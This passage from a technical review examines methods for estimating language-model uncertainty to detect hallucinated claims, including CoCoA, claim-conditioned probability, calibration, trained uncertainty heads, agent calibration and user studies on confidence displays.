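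CoCoA needs several extra answers per question. CoCoA Light avoids this with a small network that uses the model's internal representation of its answer to predict the average dissimilarity. Training the network requires sampled answers but no labels marking them right or wrong, and CoCoA Light's PRR is at most about 0.02 lower than CoCoA's.

Sampling also wastes computation on short answers. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda, Nakov and colleagues (2026) found that 30–50% of sampled trivia answers of two to four tokens repeated an earlier sample. They replaced the samples with ten candidates from beam search, which are all different, and weighted each by its probability. This raised CoCoA's average PRR on six sets of questions from 0.51 to 0.52 for base Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.59 to 0.62 for base Gemma 3 4B. For the average dissimilarity, the benefit disappeared when answers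 reached around seven tokens.

A larger problem in the same experiments is that models trained to follow instructions, which are the ones people normally chat with, gave much weaker results than their base versions. CoCoA without beam search fell from 0.59 to 0.31 on Gemma and from 0.51 to 0.40 on Llama. The main CoCoA results all come from base models.

CoCoA's lead is also small in the 2026 test by Goloburda and colleagues, which used five instruction-following models, including GPT-4.1, and removed up to 75% of the answers. On questions with a single right answer, CoCoA's three versions averaged 0.58 to 0.61, compared with 0.58 for maximum sequence probability and 0.64 for semantic density, a competing combined method. On questions with several right answers, the simplest score did about as well as the best version of CoCoA.

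### Ranking claims, with GPT-4 as the judge

The benchmark can't use sampling to score individual claims, because another sampled biography may not mention the same fact. It compares CCP with five other scores.

| Language and model | Claims | False, according to GPT-4 | ROC-AUC: CCP | ROC-AUC: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Mistral 7b | 2,499 | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| English, Jais 13b | 1,100 | 16.7% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
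| Arabic, Jais 13b | 1,031 | 17.4% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Russian, Vikhr 7b | 3,104 | 58.6% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Chinese, Yi 6b | 2,703 | 20.0% | 0.61 | 0.61 |

CCP leads except in Chinese, where P(True) ties with it. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that Yi's fine-tuning may have made it better at evaluating its own answers. For Mistral, CCP's PR-AUC is 0.46, more than twice the share of false claims, and its ROC-AUC is well above the 0.66 from the 2024 experiment. Cleaner labels could explain part of that rise, since random label errors pull any score's ROC-AUC towards 0.5. But CCP's ROC-AUC for Jais in English fell from 0.71 to 0.68.

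The main change from 2024 is in the labels. GPT-4 reasoned step by step, then labeled each claim as supported, unsupported or unknown. The benchmark excludes the unknown claims, which make up at most 8% of the total. The paper doesn't describe GPT-4 using an encyclopedia or search in this step, so the labels apparently rely on what it had already learned.

To check GPT-4's verdicts, three people labelled a random sample of claims in each language. GPT-4 agreed with them on 98% of 97 English claims, and on 89% of the claims in each of the other languages (132 in Arabic, 275 in Russian and 100 in Chinese). Vashurin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can serve as "ground truth". That seems fair for English, though the sample is small. An 11% error rate is more of a concern in Arabic, where GPT-4 labelled only 17.4% of the claims as false, because a large share of those labels could be wrong.

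The Russian figures are inconsistent. People found 15.6% of the sampled claims to be false, while GPT-4 labelled 58.6% of the full set as false, a gap far too large to be due to chance in a random sample of 275. The published F1 score, which combines the share of false claims GPT-4 caught with how often its flags were correct, is 0.80. With 89% agreement, that score would require about 60 correctly flagged false claims, but people found only about 43 false claims in the sample (15.6% of 275). Either the 15.6% is a misprint or the F1 score isn't the measure described in the table's caption.

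### MUCH: a test built for other people's methods

Testing a new white-box score on older benchmarks usually means generating and labelling the texts again, because the published data lack the model's probabilities. Dentan and colleagues designed their 2025 benchmark, MUCH, to avoid this. It supplies the model's raw scores for 24 candidate tokens at every position, along with fixed claims from their rule-based splitter, so anyone can test a new method on the same material.

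Dentan and colleagues also changed the labelling. Each question comes with a Wikipedia page that contains the answer, and they gave three relevant passages from it to each of the two labellers, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They kept an answer only if the two models agreed on every claim in it, which left 4,873 of 6,448 answers. Two people then labelled 200 of these. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.82 and 0.85 between the models and each person, and 0.92 between the two people.

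The filter makes the labels more reliable but also makes the test easier. The discarded answers were longer, averaging 5.3 claims against 4.3, and included the claims that even people tend to disagree on. A detector in real use would have to deal with those too.

Even with this advantage, CCP, the best method, catches only 48% of the false claims at a threshold that flags 10% of the true ones. If 300 of 1,000 claims are false, roughly the share in MUCH, CCP would catch 144 errors, miss 156 and raise 70 false alarms. A score that ranks claims equally well becomes less useful as the model improves, because a larger share of its flags are false alarms. If the model made only 50 errors in 1,000 claims, CCP would catch 24 of them and raise 95 false alarms.

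### Turning a score into a confidence

Readers can't use a raw score such as −6.86 until it is converted to a clearer scale. The simplest methods rescale the scores to fit between 0 and 1, or replace each score with its rank among earlier ones. Vashurin and colleagues compare these methods, which don't account for the quality of the earlier answers, with two that do.

Binned calibration, the method used by the 2023 chat website, sets a new answer's confidence to the average quality of the calibration answers in its uncertainty bin. Its weakness is that these averages may not fall steadily as uncertainty rises. If the averages for low, medium and high uncertainty are 0.80, 0.50 and 0.55, an answer with high uncertainty gets more confidence than one with medium uncertainty, perhaps only because of chance in the calibration data.

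Isotonic calibration fits a confidence curve that cannot rise as uncertainty increases. In the example, it merges the two bins that are out of order and, if they are the same size, gives the merged bin a confidence of 0.525. The benchmark's version places that value at the centre of the merged range and connects it to its neighbours with straight lines, so a more uncertain answer always gets a lower confidence. This keeps the answers in the same order, so in principle the PRR doesn't change.

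The researchers fitted each method on training examples pooled from all the question, translation and summary tasks, then measured the squared difference between confidence and AlignScore on the test examples. Binned and isotonic calibration had clearly lower errors than the two simple conversions for almost every score. Isotonic calibration changed PRR by 0.001 or less in all but one case. Binning changed it unpredictably, lowering it by 0.375 for the number of different meanings among the samples and raising it by 0.784 for P(True).

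The jump for P(True) probably means that the raw score rated better answers as more uncertain on the mixed tasks. Binning can reverse such a score because it uses the average quality in each bin, but an isotonic curve can't because it has to fall as uncertainty rises. Vashurin and colleagues recommend the isotonic method, which is sensible for a score that already ranks answers well but won't fix a poor ranking.

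A fitted confidence also depends on the answers used to fit it. The benchmark fits and tests the confidences on the same mix of tasks, so its results don't measure how reliable those confidences would be on a new kind of question.

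## Where uncertainty and falsehood come apart

Using a model's uncertainty to find its errors assumes that a model lacking a fact spreads its probability over several alternatives, that a score can measure that spread, and that a reader who sees a warning checks the claim before relying on it. Any of these assumptions can fail even if the other two hold.

### Confident errors

Suppose a model writes that a country joined a treaty in 1923, gives "1923" a probability of 0.98, and is wrong. Maximum sequence probability gives the date an uncertainty of 0.02. CCP can only lower a claim's uncertainty, so its score is at most 0.02. Generating more answers is unlikely to help, since ten samples would all contain 1923 about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). A threshold low enough to flag this date would also flag a large share of the true claims.

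Fadeeva and colleagues warned in their 2024 paper that a model trained on false data can repeat the falsehood with high probability, and that its data contain nothing about events after training ended. A different prompt can also change how confident the model is. Nakov said in the MBZUAI article on CCP that missing a fact that has changed since training is "a different kind of problem".

He is right about the cause. If a country has elected a new president since the model was trained, the training data supported the old name, and no better reading of the probabilities could reveal the change. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* similarly distinguishes hallucination, where a statement lacks support in the prompt or in what the model should have learned, from factual error, where a statement doesn't match the world.

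But the 2024 paper presents CCP as a fact-checking method, and a person who asks for the president's name gets the wrong one without a warning. Nakov's reply therefore limits what the method can show. At best, low uncertainty means that the training data supported a statement, not that the statement is true.

The usual remedy for outdated knowledge is to give the model current documents along with the question. The model can still contradict the documents or add to them, and uncertainty scores are poor at finding such errors. The same study tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people had marked passages that the supplied documents did not support. For Llama 2 13B, counting the tokens in a response gave a ROC-AUC of 0.75, while the best uncertainty score reached 0.69. Unsupported passages appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth.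 Among responses of similar length, CCP and maximum sequence probability still worked for Mistral 7B (ROC-AUC 0.64 to 0.75) but were near or below chance for both Llama 2 models.

Questions about people who don't exist are a cleaner test of whether missing knowledge produces uncertainty, because no model can have the facts. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models*, asked four small open models for biographies of 77 invented people, with names such as "Albert Einstan". If missing facts always led a model to spread probability across many possible answers, uncertainty scores should clearly separate fabricated biographies from refusals and corrections. CCP's ROC-AUC was between 0.65 and 0.80, depending on the model and on how the researchers combined the claims. Maximum probability did about as well, at 0.66 to 0.86.

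Zhang and colleagues did better on three of the four models, reaching 0.90 on one, with a method that looks up the name in Wikidata, a public database. If the model has written a biography of someone the search can't find, the method reverses the score, so that more confident text counts as more doubtful. The improvement depends on an outside source, which the uncertainty scores were meant to make unnecessary.

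### Doubt without error

A model can also spread its probability because several answers are right. For example, a model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War may give each a probability of 0.5. Maximum sequence probability then gives an uncertainty score of 0.5, even though either answer is correct. With N equally likely correct answers, the score is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.9 for ten answers. Sampling has the same weakness, because the samples can differ even when all of them are correct.

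CCP would probably not solve this, because "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians" are facts of the same kind. If the inference model labels them as contradictory, CCP counts the alternative as doubt about the answer.

Goloburda and colleagues measured the effect with 539 sets of three related questions. Each set has one question with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without more detail. GPT-5 produced the sets by rewriting existing questions, and people checked and corrected them. The table gives the average PRR over the study's five models. For the last column, the researchers mixed vague questions with clear ones and counted a response to a vague question as right only if the model asked for clarification.

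| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and vague questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 methods in the study lost accuracy in both harder settings. The models answered about as many questions correctly when there were several right answers as when there was one, so harder questions do not explain the drop.

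Vague questions cause the opposite error. When asked something like "Who won the final that year?", the models almost never requested clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence, and their uncertainty was lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. Goloburda and colleagues also cite Tim Tomov and colleagues, who found that uncertainty methods can perform almost no better than chance on ambiguous questions and gave a theoretical explanation.

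These cases need different responses. A system that lacks a fact should look it up or decline to answer, while one that faces a vague question should ask what the user means. If several answers are right, it can give any one of them. A single uncertainty number doesn't show which response is appropriate.

### Training a detector on the model's internal signals

If no fixed formula can reliably detect false claims from the model's signals, a detector might learn to do so from examples. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, including Nakov and Baldwin, took this approach in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025). They attached a small network, called an uncertainty head, to a language model and trained the head to predict which claims were false. The language model stays unchanged, so it writes the same text it would without the head.

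For each token, the head takes in the probabilities of the most likely candidates and the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. It uses the weights for only the last few tokens, but from every layer of the model. It marks which tokens belong to the claim, processes the whole text with a small transformer (the type of network that language models use), averages the results over the claim's tokens and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

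Shelmanov and colleagues also tried using the model's hidden states, the internal vectors that represent a text. Heads that used them soon began to memorize the training examples, probably because hidden states carry a lot of information about the topic. On validation biographies, heads that used attention and probabilities had a PR-AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for heads that used hidden states alone.

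For training data, each language model answered prompts such as requests for biographies. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and labelled them the same way GPT-4 did in the 2025 benchmark. The largest set had 3,300 biography prompts and cost about $100 to label for one model. The table gives the PR-AUC of heads trained only on English biographies.

| Model and test set | Guessing | CCP | Uncertainty head |
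|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B, cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B, films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B, inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B, books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B, artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B, landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B, events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 9B, English biographies | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
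| Gemma 2 9B, Russian biographies | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Chinese biographies | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, German biographies | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

The gains carry over well to new subjects and languages. For books and events, the head's PR-AUC is more than twice that of CCP. Adding training data from other subjects raised the results by at most 0.02. The head also adds less to generation time than CCP does (5% against 8.6%, excluding claim extraction). Some of the advantage comes from training on labels, since three older trained detectors also beat CCP on Mistral's biographies, with scores of 0.54 to 0.61.

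The labels have drawbacks beyond their $100 price. CCP works on any model whose probabilities are available, while each language model needs its own head and a new set of labelled answers. Training on GPT-4o's labels also brings outside knowledge back into the method. If GPT-4o and the smaller model make the same factual error, the head learns to treat that error as reliable. GPT-4o labelled the test sets too, so a head that had learned the patterns in its labelling would score well for that reason alone, an advantage CCP doesn't have. A test with human labels would separate the ability to detect hallucinations from agreement with GPT-4o.

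A trained head could in principle catch the false date, to which the model gave a probability of 0.98, if attention weights differ between recalling a fact and guessing one. PR-AUC doesn't show how many of the additional errors the head catches are confident errors like this. Shelmanov and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot help when a model has learned misinformation, because the model is then confident in it.

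### Independent tests and larger models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small open models. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested long texts from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, but they did not test CCP. They used 500 biography prompts and 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains.

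For each prompt, the model wrote one text to check and ten more for comparison. The simplest of the good methods uses an inference model to estimate the probability that each of the ten entails a given claim from the first text, then averages those probabilities. A claim missing from the other texts counts as less certain, even if it is true.

This worked about as well as more complicated methods. The best score for each model had a ROC-AUC of 0.73 to 0.80 on biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on the other subjects, using labels from FactScore's procedure. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, removing the less certain half of the claims raised the share of true ones from 72% to about 90%. Out of 1,000 claims, that removes about 230 of the 280 false ones and about 270 true ones. This is useful if accuracy matters much more than completeness.

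Token probabilities were less dependable. A biography's average token probability correlated with its accuracy at 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but at only 0.03 for both Gemini models. The service that ran Llama 4 did not supply probabilities. CCP cannot run without token probabilities, and uncertainty heads also need attention weights, which normally require a copy of the model. The remaining options for closed models are asking the model how confident it is and repeated sampling, which Bouchard and colleagues found gained little beyond five extra texts.

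A score that works on one task may also fail on another. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* describes the link between uncertainty and hallucination as "often weak". When the researchers kept the same model but changed the task, the rankings of the 46 scores had an average agreement of only 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They tested three small models from 2023, so the numbers may not apply to newer models. But anyone using such a score would still need to test it on their own task first.

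### Agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools and reading the results. An early false assumption can spoil every later step. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had agents state at every step how likely they were to succeed. They compared these estimates with the outcomes, using a calibration error that averages the gap between stated and actual success rates.

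On 300 questions that required looking up articles, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 72% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, 66%. But Gemini's calibration error was 0.25, about twice Qwen's 0.13, and it was overconfident at every step. Its confidence still helped distinguish successful runs from failed ones. This is one comparison on short tasks, but it is a reason not to assume that a more capable model is better calibrated.

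The researchers also ran two smaller models on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, where a planning program could identify each wrong action. The first error came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama 3.1 8B. The models' average stated confidence in their action at that step was about 0.85. The agent later undid the damage in roughly six out of ten of these runs, but no more than one in ten succeeded because doing so had taken too many steps, so a warning that comes after the damage is visible is of little use.

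Llama's estimates of overall success had a ROC-AUC of 0.29, meaning that the model was usually more confident in runs that went on to fail than in runs that succeeded. The number of steps taken so far was a better predictor, with a ROC-AUC of 0.77. Lin and colleagues tested only stated confidence, so token probabilities might have revealed uncertainty at the first wrong step.

Even accurate confidence in each step would not be enough to calculate the chance of completing the task, because errors tended to cluster in the same runs. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the actual success rates of the first 20 steps gives a 49% chance of no errors in those steps, but 62% of runs had none.

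### Whether readers act on a warning

Even a good uncertainty score is useful to readers only if it changes what they do. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied confidence and source indicators in chatbots through interviews, a survey of 1,000 American AI users and an experiment with 5,151 people. All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and one said it would help decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is how developers hope readers will use uncertainty scores.

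The people interviewed disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so users didn't need to. For someone who interprets it that way, a confidence indicator makes a confident error more dangerous. In the survey, most people said they verified answers at least sometimes, but mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at sources, and less by using the chatbot's confidence.

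In the experiment, people saw a right or wrong answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with one of several indicators or none. They rated its accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, then learned whether the answer was correct and rated both again. The indicators had a small effect on the first ratings and none on the second. The first result is more relevant, because ordinary users aren't told whether an answer is correct, and someone who has been told no longer needs an indicator. But the ratings measured people's impressions, not whether they would have checked the answer.

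Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured whether people check a model's answers. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or open the links provided. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each reasoning step, some saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and the rest saw no uncertainty information.

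Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often. Showing scores for each reasoning step made them search and open links less, as if they were relying on the scores instead of checking. None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate, although Villavicencio and colleagues note that the questions may have been too hard for the displays to help.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) got a better result with AI-based search. People in their first experiment relied too much on the AI when it was wrong, but in a second, colour-coded highlighting helped people notice errors and decide more accurately. The quality of the highlighting may explain part of the difference from the medical study. That study coloured words by their raw token probability, which includes doubt about wording, and its designers kept confident wrong answers because current models produce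 them. CCP would remove some of the misleading colour but leave the confident errors unmarked.
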